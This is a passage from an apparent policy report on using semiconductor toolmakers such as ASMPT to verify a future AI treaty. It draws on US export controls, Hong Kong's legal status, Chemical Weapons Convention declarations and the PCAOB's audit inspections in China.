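Singapore also gives ASMPT tax breaks. Under a Pioneer Certificate, the group's main Singapore subsidiary pays no tax on profits from making certain semiconductor products until the end of 2031. A second incentive reduces the tax rate on other qualifying income until the end of 2030. Both depend on criteria that ASMPT does not publish. Such criteria usually concern investment and jobs, but the government could presumably add conditions when the incentives come up for renewal.

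These incentives are worth less than they used to be, because ASMPT now pays a top-up tax wherever its effective rate falls below a global minimum of 15%. In the first half of 2026 it set aside HK$46 million for this tax on its operations in Singapore, Portugal and Hungary. Without the incentives, the Singapore subsidiary would pay the normal 17%. On a hypothetical HK$500 million of profit, the difference between 15% and 17% is HK$10 million. The real difference is somewhat larger because the minimum tax exempts some profit based on payroll and equipment. Even so, it is tiny compared with the gross profit ASMPT has at stake in China, so if Singapore wants reports, it will have to require them by law.

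### How American rules reach a bonder made in Singapore

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, claims authority over some goods that never enter the United States. Its foreign direct product rules treat a foreign-made item as subject to American law if American technology or software played a certain part in producing it. A chip tool can fall under these rules if it contains a chip made with American equipment, as almost any modern bonder does.

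In December 2024 BIS (2024) created two such rules for chipmaking tools and also restricted sales of some HBM. According to Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024), one rule covers a short list of advanced tools and applies if the seller knows, or is aware of a high probability, that a tool is going to China, Macau or another destination under an American arms embargo. The other covers a much longer list of tools, but only if the buyer is marked "footnote 5" on the Entity List, which names organisations that exporters need a licence to supply. BIS added 140 organisations to that list at the same time, and according to Holland & Knight (2024) they were in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore.

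Both rules exempt tools from 33 countries, including Japan, the Netherlands, Germany, Portugal and the United Kingdom, but not Singapore, Malaysia, South Korea or Taiwan. An American rule could therefore block a machine from ASMPT's Singapore factory but not the same machine from one of its German factories.

CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* reports that the country-wide limits now include more equipment for HBM and advanced packaging. The additions appear to be machines that etch and fill the vertical channels through a die, rather than machines that join dies. A TCB tool fits better under 3B991, an older and looser entry on the American control list that includes equipment for making many bonds in one operation. A TCB tool does this each time it presses down a die, while a wire bonder makes its joints one by one. Entry 3B991 is on the longer list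 but not the short one.

If that reading is right, ASMPT needs an American licence to send a TCB tool from Singapore to a footnote 5 factory but usually not to any other Chinese factory. People in the industry seem to have read the rules the same way. TrendForce's *Hanmi Semiconductor Rumored to Halt TC Bonder Exports to China* (May 2025) relayed an unconfirmed report that Hanmi, a Korean maker of these tools, had told Chinese customers it would stop shipping them. That would probably not have been news if Washington had already banned the sales. So the United States restricts sales of finished HBM to China but leaves Chinese firms fairly free to buy the machines that stack it.

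| Buyer of a TCB tool | Is an American licence needed? |
|---|---|
| Footnote 5 factory in China, tool made in Singapore or Malaysia | Yes, and BIS would probably refuse it |
| Unlisted factory that a footnote 5 company half owns, tool made in Singapore or Malaysia | Not at present, but yes if the suspended affiliates rule takes effect |
| Other Chinese packaging factory, tool made in Singapore or Malaysia | Probably not |
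| Footnote 5 factory in China, tool made in Germany | Probably not, because Germany is exempt |

The affiliates rule in the second row, which dates from September 2025, extends the restrictions on a listed organisation to any company at least half owned by listed parties. Kharon's *BIS 50 Percent Affiliates Rule FAQ* notes that their stakes add up, so exports to a company with one listed owner at 35% and another at 15% would also need a licence. An exporter that knows of a listed owner but cannot establish the size of its stake must apply for a licence before going ahead.

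Washington suspended the rule in November 2025 as part of a trade truce with Beijing. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the pause until 10 January 2027. Kharon links the extension to talks on a broader deal with China. If the rule takes effect, ASMPT would have to research who owns its Chinese customers, a kind of research that China's 2026 supply-chain decree makes riskier. It would also have to send Washington more applications, and therefore more information about Chinese factories.

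### The bill that would stop the service visits

Congress is considering a much stricter measure, the MATCH Act, which would give allied governments about eight months to copy American controls on critical chipmaking equipment. The United States would then impose its own controls on exports from countries that had not done so. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) does not name bonders, but officials would have to review its list of covered equipment every year. They could add any machine that China does not make in high volume to a standard comparable with the market leader's, and TCB tools might well meet that test.

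The bill also requires a licence for all servicing at key Chinese chip factories, with the same presumption of refusal that applies to sales. Servicing includes installation, repair, training, software updates and remote troubleshooting. The requirement covers any machine that American rules can reach, which would probably include a wire bonder because of the chips inside it. The key factories include those making advanced chips and, subject to some conditions, those of the chipmaker SMIC and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. Existing foreign-owned plants are exempt.

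A treaty body should worry about this clause. It would most want to know about companies like CXMT, because a memory maker with TCB tools can try to make HBM. If ASMPT's engineers could not visit CXMT or log in to its machines, American export policy would be removing a source of evidence that an AI treaty might need. Supporters of the clause could fairly reply that a factory without repairs or parts will also make fewer chips. A treaty could keep some of the evidence and some of the limit on chip production by allowing safety repairs and inspections on condition that the toolmaker reports them.

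The bill counts Hong Kong as part of China and restricts supplies to any factory of a toolmaker headquartered in China. If ASMPT had kept its headquarters in Hong Kong instead of moving to Singapore, its factories might have lost access to American and allied components.

As of early December 2026 the bill had not become law. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) carried a report that senators planned to attach it and two AI chip bills to the annual defence bill. Semafor reported that the White House opposed all three. On 3 December, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026) relayed news that the Senate banking committee's chairman had endorsed the chip measures.

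European governments object to the bill's reach. At a meeting on 30 November, Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden joined the Netherlands in opposing it, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). The EU's trade chief, Maros Sefcovic, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". These governments would probably object as strongly to an American order that made foreign toolmakers report on their customers, but a treaty they had negotiated would avoid this problem.

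### What a licence application tells Washington

A licence application is the closest thing today to the reports that supplier-based verification would need. Suppose the Suzhou factory has a footnote 5 mark and ASMPT applies to sell it the four bonders. The process would go roughly like this:

1. ASMPT works out which control entry covers the machine and checks the buyer, its address and its known owners against the American lists.
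2. The factory signs a statement about what it will make with the bonders, and usually promises not to resell or move them without permission.
3. ASMPT files the application with BIS. It names the purchaser, any middleman, the company that will receive the machines and the final user, with addresses, and gives the model, quantity, price and intended use.
4. For most licensed goods worth more than US$50,000 and bound for the mainland, the applicant also needs an end-user statement from China's Ministry of Commerce.
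5. Officials from the Commerce, Defense, State and Energy departments review the file and can ask for more, such as technical details or the names of the factory's own customers.
6. If BIS grants the licence, it can attach conditions, such as proof of delivery, and American officials may later ask to visit the factory.

By the end, Washington would know the buyer, the site, the number of machines and the planned use. ASMPT's ordinary sales records are likely to show less about the use. Beijing would also have taken part, through the ministry's statement. American officials have inspected some Chinese companies with the ministry's help. In August 2023 BIS took 27 Chinese organisations off a list of firms it had been unable to check.

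Chinese buyers go along with this because they want the goods. A treaty could offer the same bargain by letting China keep buying some bonders and making reports a condition of each sale. If it banned sales, it would have nothing to offer in return for the reports.

The application becomes less useful once the machine arrives. As Avellar and Grunewald explain for AI chips, BIS's files show how much an exporter has shipped to a customer over time but not what is in the building now. The general record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs, though BIS does require certain approved data centres to keep them and report twice a year. A similar duty on buyers of TCB tools would provide much of the missing information, and ASMPT's service visits could be used to check the logs.

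Avellar and Grunewald also describe how an auditor could check a licence against the purchase order, the carrier's tracking data and the warehouse receipt. For a shipment from Singapore, the auditor would also need Singapore's customs records, because exporters file shipment details with the American government only for goods leaving the United States.

The larger gap is that most sales need no licence application. If the Suzhou factory is not on the list, ASMPT can probably sell it a TCB tool without telling the US government. Where refusal is almost certain, companies have little reason to apply, so BIS learns least about the trade it has in effect prohibited. US law also keeps licence files confidential unless the government decides that releasing them serves the national interest, so a treaty body could not count on seeing them.

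Washington has gone a little further with ASMPT's customers. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires contract chipmakers and packaging companies to presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted AI chip unless they can show otherwise, for example because BIS trusts the designer or because an approved packaging company vouches for the number of transistors. Chipmakers must also report to BIS on some of the designers they work for. In November 2026 BIS made the presumption harder to overcome, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026). The same rule requires licences for AI chips going to countries including Singapore and Malaysia, because Washington fears that buyers there will pass them on.

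These duties are a useful precedent for a treaty because they require private companies to find out what their customers are doing and tell a government. But they cover the chips that pass through a factory, not the machines inside it, and they rely on the threat of losing access to American technology. A packaging company in Suzhou that serves only Chinese designers and already lacks American supplies has little reason to comply.

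### Hong Kong as part of China

American export rules treated Hong Kong as a separate destination until 2020, under a 1992 law that recognised the city's autonomy. Companies could send many goods there without the licence they would have needed for the mainland. On 30 June 2020, as Beijing imposed the National Security Law, the Commerce Department withdrew the special exceptions for Hong Kong. President Trump ordered an end to the city's separate treatment two weeks later, and in December BIS moved Hong Kong under China in its list of destinations.

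American export rules treat goods that stop in Hong Kong differently from goods that only pass through. If ASMPT orders an American laser for its Malaysian factory and the parcel only changes planes in Hong Kong, the shipment counts as an export to Malaysia. If ASMPT's logistics company in Hong Kong takes the laser into its warehouse and decides later where to send it, the shipment counts as an export to China and the supplier may need a licence. This gives ASMPT a reason to buy parts through Singapore instead.

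Hong Kong is still a separate customs territory, so counts of bonders based on trade statistics can be misleading. A bonder shipped from Singapore to a Hong Kong warehouse and then to Shenzhen may appear in Singapore's figures as an export to Hong Kong. A treaty body would need the address where an engineer installed the machine.

### Manus and the limits of a Singapore address

A Singapore base did little to protect Manus, an AI agent that does tasks such as research and web design with little supervision. The Chinese start-up Butterfly Effect launched it in March 2025, and within months had moved its headquarters to Singapore and dismissed most of its staff in China. In December 2025 Meta, the American owner of Facebook, agreed to buy the company for a reported US$2 billion or more, and said that no Chinese ownership would remain.

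In January 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce said it would examine whether the deal complied with Chinese rules on technology exports and overseas investment. In March, newspapers reported that officials had called two of the founders to Beijing for questioning and then barred them from leaving the country. In April the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, prohibited the purchase and told the parties to undo it.

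Beijing evidently regarded Manus as Chinese because Chinese engineers had developed it in China, regardless of the company's current address. Beijing could also reach the founders. Singapore could protect the company's office and bank accounts, but it could not protect a Singapore-based manager visiting Beijing.

ASMPT is hard to describe as a Chinese firm in disguise. A Dutch company founded it in Hong Kong in 1975, and no mainland national sat on its board at the end of 2025. Its TCB tools come mainly from research led in Singapore, so Beijing could not easily claim them as Chinese technology. Beijing would have a stronger claim to machines that ASMPT's Shanghai company develops, and the group has been investing in that company. Chinese law also allows officials to stop foreigners from leaving during an investigation, so any executive who visits the mainland could face an exit ban.

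In other ways ASMPT is more exposed than Manus was. Manus had already given up its Chinese business and most of its Chinese staff, so Beijing had to act against the founders and the deal. ASMPT still has a large workforce and many customers in the mainland, so Beijing could punish it for a report without having to argue about the company's nationality.

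## Chemical weapons declarations in mainland China and Hong Kong

Companies in mainland China and Hong Kong already report on their factories every year under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty that came into force in 1997 and now has 193 member states. The treaty covers ordinary chemical companies as well as armies because some ingredients of nerve gas and mustard gas are also used to make pesticides, plastics and ink. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, receives the reports and sends out inspectors.

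### From a chemical plant to The Hague

The Convention lists the chemicals of greatest concern in three schedules. Schedule 1 includes nerve agents such as sarin, which have almost no peaceful use. Schedule 2 covers chemicals with some commercial uses, and Schedule 3 covers those that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene. States must also declare plants that make large amounts of most other organic chemicals.

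For a mainland plant that makes phosgene for plastics, the process goes roughly like this:

1. The plant gets a government permit and records how much phosgene it makes.
2. It reports its figures to the local agency responsible for the Convention. Provinces have such agencies, and so do some cities and counties with a lot of chemical industry.
3. An office in the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology combines the reports into a national declaration.
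4. China sends the declaration to the OPCW. The figures for the past year are due by 31 March, and plans for Schedule 2 and 3 sites are due about two months before the year begins.
5. The OPCW chooses some of the declared sites, and its inspectors compare each plant with its declaration.

The company never sends its data abroad itself, so it does not need the approval that mainland data law requires for giving records to foreign authorities. Regulations from 1995 put the reporting duties on companies, and the ministry still adds detail. In February 2025 it issued trial standards for this reporting, according to CIRS's *National Controlled Chemicals Data Reporting and Chemical Weapons Convention Declaration Work Standards* (2025).

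China files its declarations on time. OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) lists it as one of only 72 states that met the March 2026 deadline. Singapore warned the OPCW that it might miss that deadline, and it did. It had also been four days late the year before.

### How often inspectors visit

China declared 1,450 plant sites for 2022, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Report on the Implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention in China* (2023). Of these, 1,390 were large enough to be open to inspection, about 28% of all such sites in the world. OPCW inspectors had made 475 industry inspections in China by April 2023. Shen (2026), in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Shen Bo, Head of the Chinese Delegation*, put the total at more than 540 by March 2026. (A larger figure of 710, for March 2025, also counts visits to places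 where Japan abandoned chemical weapons during the Second World War.)

The two industry totals imply about 22 inspections a year, a rate at which inspectors would need more than 60 years to visit every Chinese site once. The world average is about 25 years, based on the OPCW's 200 industry inspections in 2024 and the 5,072 sites open to inspection. China's rate is lower partly because the Convention caps inspections of Schedule 3 sites and unscheduled plants, which make up most of the total, at a combined 20 a year per country.

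An AI treaty should not copy that limit. Far fewer factories package AI processors than make chemicals, so inspectors could probably visit each one every year.

Inspectors mostly find careless paperwork. OPCW (2025) reports that 108 of the 200 inspections in 2024 ended with a request for fuller information in the declaration, and 11 raised issues that needed more attention. Wrong declarations also sent inspectors to three plants that were not subject to inspection. Shen says the inspections in China have left no outstanding issues. That may well be true, but it is evidence only about the sites that China declared.

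A dishonest government can file an incomplete declaration under the same system, as Syria did. It joined the Convention in 2013 and declared its weapons programme, but OPCW staff found gaps in the declaration. Syria then amended it 20 times, adding a weapons factory and four research sites. At the end of 2024 the OPCW still had 19 unresolved questions. The International Atomic Energy Agency failed in a similar way in Iraq, and *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes other failures. Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site, but none did in 2024. A government would need good evidence before accusing another so openly, and a toolmaker's records could supply some.

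### How the Convention reached Hong Kong

Article 13 of Hong Kong's Basic Law makes Beijing responsible for foreign affairs that concern the city. Article 151 lets Hong Kong make its own agreements in fields such as trade, finance and shipping, under the name "Hong Kong, China". Under Article 153, Beijing decides whether a treaty China has joined will apply in Hong Kong, after asking the city's government for its views.

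Beijing used Article 153 to extend the Chemical Weapons Convention to Hong Kong, according to the city's Trade and Industry Department's *Chemical Weapons (Convention) Ordinance*. Hong Kong then needed its own statute, because a treaty alone does not put duties on companies there. The legislature passed the Chemical Weapons (Convention) Ordinance in July 2003, and it took effect in June 2004, seven years after the Convention came into force. The delay probably did little harm because Hong Kong has little chemical industry, but a similar delay in an AI treaty would give companies time to move machines and records.

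Hong Kong's *Chemical Weapons (Convention) Ordinance* (Legislative Council, 2003), as enacted, imposes the treaty's obligations on specific kinds of people. The operator of a plant expected to make more than 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical in a year must have a permit. The operator must also tell the Trade and Industry Department where the plant is, who owns it, which chemicals it handles and why, and must keep records for at least three years. Anyone who fails to report without a reasonable excuse can be imprisoned for a year and fined HK$100,000.

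Customs officers can enter declared plants and demand relevant information from any computer "accessible from the premises", which seems to include a server in another country. When the OPCW wants to inspect a site, the head of customs authorises the visit. No court may stop or delay the inspection until it is over. The Ordinance also makes it a crime to leak what the government learns about a business, but allows disclosure for the purposes of the Convention.

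So a plant manager in Hong Kong who reports to the government has legal cover, because local law requires the report. A similar law on bonding machines would also protect the ASMPT employee with the delivery note for Suzhou. A customer's confidentiality clause would be mostly unenforceable against that employee, because courts do not normally enforce a promise to break the law.

### A similar law for bonding machines

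The Ordinance is a fairly complete model. Many of its clauses follow British and Australian statutes, so Singapore, whose law also has English roots, could adapt them easily.

| Part of the Ordinance | What it does for chemicals | A version for bonding machines |
|---|---|---|
| Schedules | List the chemicals, and a minister can update them when the Convention changes | List machine types, beginning with TCB tools |
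| Permits (section 8) | Operators need one above a set quantity | A factory needs one for each TCB tool |
| Reports and records (section 12) | Cover location, owner, chemicals and purpose | Cover serial number, address, owner and use |
| Requests for information (section 13) | Reach any person who can help with a declaration | Toolmakers send sales and service records regularly, without waiting for a request |
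| Inspections (section 27) | Let OPCW teams enter, with official escorts | Let inspectors check the machines against the maker's list |
| False statements (section 36) | Up to two years in prison and a fine of HK$200,000 | The same prison term and a much larger fine |

The HK$200,000 fine would have to rise because it is only about US$26,000, a little over 1% of the illustrative US$2 million price of one TCB tool.

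Hong Kong has few chip factories, so permits for owners would matter little there. Its law would mainly need to cover ASMPT's trading and logistics companies. On the mainland, the State Council would have to issue regulations for both factories and toolmakers and choose a ministry to run the system. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology has the experience, but it is also responsible for helping China's chip industry grow, so its officials might not look very hard for undeclared bonders.

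A yearly count of TCB tools might be a good modest start, since it would get companies and ministries used to reporting before much depended on the results. Baker found that all the strongest nuclear verification systems followed weaker ones, and recommends building an incomplete system for AI early, with powers that states can extend quickly.

### Reporting on someone else's factory

The comparison with chemicals is weakest on the point that matters most for ASMPT, which is that it would be reporting on its customers, while a chemical plant declares its own activities. The Convention's closest equivalents to ASMPT are the companies that make chemical reactors and valves, and they have no regular declarations to make. China restricts exports of some chemical equipment, but under a separate control that does not produce reports to the OPCW.

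Section 13 of Hong Kong's Ordinance comes closer, because it lets the government demand information from any "person" who can help with a declaration, not just the plant's operator. An equipment supplier that knew what a customer had installed could receive such a demand, and ignoring it without a reasonable excuse is a crime. Still, a power to question suppliers occasionally is much weaker than a duty on every supplier to report every machine.

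Filing an honest declaration also gives a chemical company's customers no reason to leave, whereas ASMPT might lose orders if Chinese factories thought a rival would not report its sales. That is another reason to put the same duty on every maker of TCB tools, including Chinese ones. If China joined the treaty, its government could impose that duty on Chinese toolmakers, and buyers would gain nothing by switching. Without China in the treaty, Chinese toolmakers would be exempt and could advertise their exemption.

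The Convention does collect one kind of information from the seller's side. When a Schedule 2 or 3 chemical crosses a border, both the exporting and importing states declare the quantity, so the OPCW can compare the two figures, much as a treaty body would compare ASMPT's list with a factory's. Of the 807 transfers in 2023 that were big enough to require declaration, 567, or 70%, showed discrepancies. Most are probably innocent, because states declare yearly totals and may treat mixtures or goods in transit differently. But so many innocent mismatches would make it easy to overlook one that isn't innocent.

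Bonders should be easier to match because they are large, expensive and individually numbered, so nobody has to add up tonnes. They are more like Schedule 1 chemicals, for which both states notify the OPCW of each transfer. Both sides reported 28 of the 29 such transfers in the declarations for 2023. A treaty should therefore require a separate entry for each machine, because yearly totals by country would leave the treaty body with the same confusion that the OPCW has.

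### Every declaration passes through Beijing

Hong Kong collects its own information, but *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, says the city submits its declarations "through the central government". The OPCW's list of states that have filed has no separate entry for Hong Kong.

This is a minor weakness for chemical plants, since each plant's figures would go through its own government anyway. It is more serious for supplier-based verification, which depends on comparing two independent accounts. If ASMPT's logistics company in Hong Kong declared four bonders delivered to Suzhou and the factory declared three, an official in Beijing could change the Hong Kong figure to three before the treaty body saw either declaration.

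Negotiators could ask for Hong Kong to report directly. The city is a member of the World Trade Organization in its own right, and Beijing has accepted foreign inspection of audit papers, which are also sensitive. But Beijing would probably treat an AI treaty as a matter of national security under Article 13, not as ordinary trade under Article 151. It could still authorise direct reports but would have little reason to do so.

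A Singapore law covering ASMPT's whole installed base would avoid this problem, because the company's headquarters would not have to report through Beijing. The law should include machines that ASMPT's Shanghai company makes and sells within the mainland, because no customs office outside China would record them.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a weaker guide to an AI treaty without China, because China has been a member of the Convention from the beginning. Under such a treaty, Hong Kong would have no Article 153 decision to carry out and would almost certainly not pass an ordinance. The Convention does offer a small precedent for reporting by sellers. In their declarations for 2023, seven member states reported exporting four Schedule 3 chemicals to three states outside the Convention. Singapore could report TCB tools sold to China in the same way, and could add the buyers' names and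 addresses.

The exporters in those seven states ran little risk. The only countries outside the Convention are Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan, and none of them could threaten to cut a chemical company's sales by two-fifths.

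## How Beijing came to allow inspection of audit papers

China's chemical declarations reach The Hague through Chinese officials, who can decide what goes into them. In August 2022 Beijing accepted a more intrusive arrangement for the audits of Chinese companies listed in New York. It let American inspectors choose which audits to examine, read the files without deletions and question the auditors. Beijing had refused all of this for more than a decade. The case is a useful comparison for ASMPT because auditors and toolmakers are both private firms that keep records about their customers.

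### Secrecy rules and the cases against the audit firms

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after the Enron scandal, inspects the accounting firms that audit companies listed in the United States. Its inspectors read a firm's working papers, which record what the auditors checked and how they reached their opinion, and judge whether the auditors did enough. They do not repeat the audit. The PCAOB inspects firms in more than 50 jurisdictions.

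*Updates on Audit Oversight Cooperation Between U.S. PCAOB and Chinese Authorities* (Lee 2022) describes the secrecy rules that the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) issued in October 2009. A foreign regulator needed Chinese approval to inspect a firm on the mainland. Chinese officials then had to lead the inspection, or the foreign regulator had to rely on their results. An accounting firm in Shanghai with clients in New York could not easily obey both countries' rules.

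American regulators first tried to force the firms to choose between American and Chinese law. In December 2012 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, brought a case against the Chinese affiliates of Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PwC, and against a fifth firm. The SEC was investigating nine Chinese companies for possible fraud, and the auditors had refused to hand over their papers for fear of breaking Chinese law. In January 2014 an SEC judge barred the four big affiliates from auditing American-listed companies for six months. They appealed, and the ban never took effect. In February 2015 each of the four agreed to pay US$500,000 and to follow set procedures for future SEC requests for papers.

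By then some papers were arriving separately, under a memorandum that the CSRC and China's finance ministry had signed with the PCAOB in May 2013. The Chinese side agreed to supply papers for American enforcement cases if the papers contained no state secrets. This helped with investigations of suspected wrongdoing but not with routine inspections.

The cases against the firms achieved little because the firms could not change Chinese law. A treaty that fined ASMPT for failing to deliver logs from Shanghai would have the same problem.

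In 2016 the two sides tried a pilot inspection of one mainland firm. According to Lee, the PCAOB could not finish it because Chinese officials withheld some papers and blacked out parts of others, citing sensitive information or state secrets. South China Morning Post's *China’s securities regulator signals willingness to work with US over audit inspections* reports a more favourable account from the CSRC, which said it had helped the PCAOB review the firm's quality controls and the papers of three listed companies. Both accounts could be true, since the PCAOB could have seen most of the papers and still lacked important ones.

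China then wrote its position into Article 177 of the Securities Law, revised in December 2019. The article bars foreign securities regulators from directly investigating or collecting evidence on the mainland. It also bars anyone from giving foreigners documents about securities business without the consent of the CSRC and other competent authorities. But it lets the CSRC set up cooperation with foreign regulators, so Beijing could later change its policy without changing the law.

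### The delisting deadline

In April 2020 Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed on Nasdaq, disclosed that staff had invented about US$310 million of sales. That December the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act became law, shifting the threat of penalties from auditors to their clients. If the PCAOB found that a foreign authority prevented it from inspecting audit firms "completely", the SEC had to identify the listed companies that used those firms. After three such years in a row, the SEC had to ban trading in their shares.

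The PCAOB made that finding for both mainland China and Hong Kong in December 2021. PCAOB (2021) counted 15 firms in the two places, which had signed audit reports for 191 public companies worth about US$1.9 trillion. The finding included Hong Kong because Beijing's restrictions also affected firms there, which often audit mainland companies and keep papers on the mainland. Flook (2021) reports in *PCAOB Issues Report on China, Hong Kong Determinations* that Chinese officials insisted on reviewing papers before the PCAOB saw them. The PCAOB had worked within similar legal requirements elsewhere through agreements with more than 20 foreign authorities. In a statement carried by China's State Council, the CSRC replied that the PCAOB had not described China's efforts objectively and that a cooperative arrangement would be normal international practice.

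Beijing moved quickly once the SEC began naming companies in March 2022. In early April the CSRC published draft secrecy rules that no longer required Chinese officials to lead inspections. That month it also began handing over audit papers for three new PCAOB investigations. By late August more than 160 companies were on the SEC's list and could have lost their American listings in 2024.

In a speech in May, summarised in Chinese by the Beijing lawyer Li Shoushuang, the SEC official YJ Fischer suggested that companies Beijing considered too sensitive to inspect could leave US exchanges voluntarily, while the rest stayed and complied. In August five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina, Sinopec and China Life, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. Two weeks later, on 26 August, the CSRC and the finance ministry signed the agreement with the PCAOB.

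The timing is strong evidence that the deadline changed Beijing's mind. American officials had sought access for nearly 20 years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and Issues for Congress* (2022), and Chinese officials had long known what the Americans wanted. Under the Act, refusal would hurt China's own companies financially, at a time when the economy was weak and the government wanted them to keep raising money abroad.

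### What the two sides agreed

The regulators did not publish the agreement, so Davis Polk's *U.S. and Chinese regulators made progress on PCAOB oversight* (2022) relies on what each side said publicly about it. The main American account is the PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) of 26 August. The CSRC gave its version in answers to reporters, and the Chinese law firm Han Kun compared them with the American statements.

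| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing audits | The PCAOB chooses alone, without consulting Chinese officials | The two sides discuss plans for inspections in advance |
| Papers | Inspectors see complete papers and keep what they need | The PCAOB gets papers through the Chinese regulator |
| Interviews | Inspectors can question anyone who worked on the audit | Chinese officials take part and assist |
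| Sensitive data | Inspectors look at it under a "view only" procedure but can keep it to support a finding | Special procedures protect personal information and some other data |
| Use | The PCAOB can pass everything to the SEC, which can use it in any of its cases | The inspections are of audit firms, and the listed companies are not their subject |

The two accounts are mostly consistent. The PCAOB picks an audit and tells the CSRC, which gets the papers from the firm and hands them over. An American inspector then asks the questions in an interview, with a Chinese official present. The two sides could still disagree over how the papers are used, since the CSRC releases them for an inspection of the auditor, but the SEC may use them in a case against the auditor's listed client.

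Inspectors worked in Hong Kong in the first year. Article 177's ban on gathering evidence does not extend to the city, so Beijing could approve sending the papers there without having American officials work in Shanghai. According to the South China Morning Post, China had never before let audit records leave the mainland for inspection. The mainland's Covid quarantine was much stricter than Hong Kong's by that autumn, which probably also mattered.

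If China joined an AI treaty, inspectors could go to Hong Kong and read ASMPT's service logs for the Suzhou factory on the same terms, with the view-only procedure covering the engineers' names. The ministry that collected the logs could still warn the factory.

The PCAOB had less reason than a treaty body would to worry about warning firms before an inspection, because an auditor's file on last year's accounts should already be closed, and American rules forbid firms to remove papers from a closed file. A factory can move a bonder overnight, so the treaty body might have to send someone to Suzhou before asking for the logs.

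### Eight audits in nine weeks

From September to November 2022 the PCAOB sent more than 30 staff to Hong Kong. According to a second PCAOB *FACT SHEET* (2022), from December, the inspectors examined eight audits at two firms, KPMG Huazhen on the mainland and PwC in Hong Kong. They deliberately chose from the kinds of audit that Beijing had previously withheld, including audits of large state-owned companies. They started with five and added three, one of them because a firm disclosed new information on the first day. Chinese officials handed over all the documents on time and without deletions, and arranged every interview. On 15 December the PCAOB withdrew its 2021 finding, which stopped the countdown to delisting.

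In reports published in May 2023, the inspectors found serious deficiencies in all four of the audits they reviewed at KPMG Huazhen and three of the four at PwC Hong Kong, meaning the auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinions. That is 88%, against about 40% for all the audits the PCAOB reviewed in its 2022 inspections. A deficiency does not mean that the company's accounts were wrong. The sample was also small and weighted towards risky audits, and the PCAOB had already said the results resembled those of other first inspections around the world.

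So it seems that nobody cleaned up the audits before the inspection. This is weaker evidence that the files held everything of interest, because Chinese officials would have had no particular reason to hide poor auditing but might have cared a great deal about hiding a few lines on an oil field.

In November 2023 the PCAOB fined three China-based firms and four individuals a total of US$7.9 million (Williams, *Chair Williams Statement on the PCAOB’s Enforcement Orders Against China-Based Firms*, 2023). PwC's mainland and Hong Kong firms were fined US$7 million of this because staff had shared answers to internal training tests. In July 2025 the board revoked the registration of Centurion ZD, a small Hong Kong firm, and fined it US$75,000 over its work for Luckin Coffee and two other companies (Bloomberg Tax, *US Audit Board Chair Presses China Inspection Access on Last Day*, 2025).

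The firms and their staff paid these fines, and nobody accused the Chinese government of anything, which must have made the agreement easier for Beijing to accept. A treaty body that found an undeclared bonder would come close to accusing Beijing of cheating, or at least of failing to control its factories.

### Access in 2025 and 2026

Inspections continued in June 2023, when a second team went to Hong Kong to examine the audits of about a dozen companies, including Tencent Music, Didi and NetEase, according to Taipei Times (2023). That November the SEC's chairman confirmed in *Statement on PCAOB Enforcement Actions Regarding China-based Firms* (Gensler, 2023) that the PCAOB had again been able to do its job.

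In 2025 the main threat to the arrangement came from Washington. House Republicans proposed abolishing the PCAOB and giving its work to the SEC, and opponents warned that access in China might lapse because the PCAOB, not the SEC, had signed the agreement. The proposal was dropped from that year's budget bill. A treaty that relies on side agreements between agencies could lose access in the same way, so states should name the treaty body as the party to any access agreement.

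American officials have since become more suspicious of China. In February 2026 the SEC's new chairman, Paul Atkins, told senators that Chinese auditors would be one of the main issues for the PCAOB's new leaders. Roland (2026), in *US SEC’s Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*, describes the concern as a suspicion that China may be "gaming" the agreement. But by late October 2026 the PCAOB had announced no new finding of obstruction, and its inspectors were working in Shanghai. Its chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, watched them that month on the first visit to the mainland by a head of the board since the agreement, according to Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026). He also met the head of the CSRC and a vice-minister of finance in Beijing.

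The agreement has lasted four years, through a trade war and a change of government in Washington. Beijing can still end access, as it could in 2019, because Article 177 remains in force and officials could fail to approve the next batch of papers. The American side could respond by reviving its finding that access was incomplete. The PCAOB must decide every year whether it has complete access, and the law sets the consequence if it does not. In December 2022 Congress shortened the period before delisting from three years to two. An AI treaty would benefit from a similar yearly decision, because members would otherwise be tempted to overlook small obstructions.

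### Keeping secrets out of the files

In February 2023 the CSRC and three other Chinese agencies issued final secrecy rules for companies that list abroad. The rules took effect on 31 March and replaced those of 2009. Unlike the old rules, they clearly cover mainland businesses listed through an offshore parent company, such as one in the Cayman Islands. ASMPT probably falls outside them because it is a foreign-run group whose managers are in Singapore.

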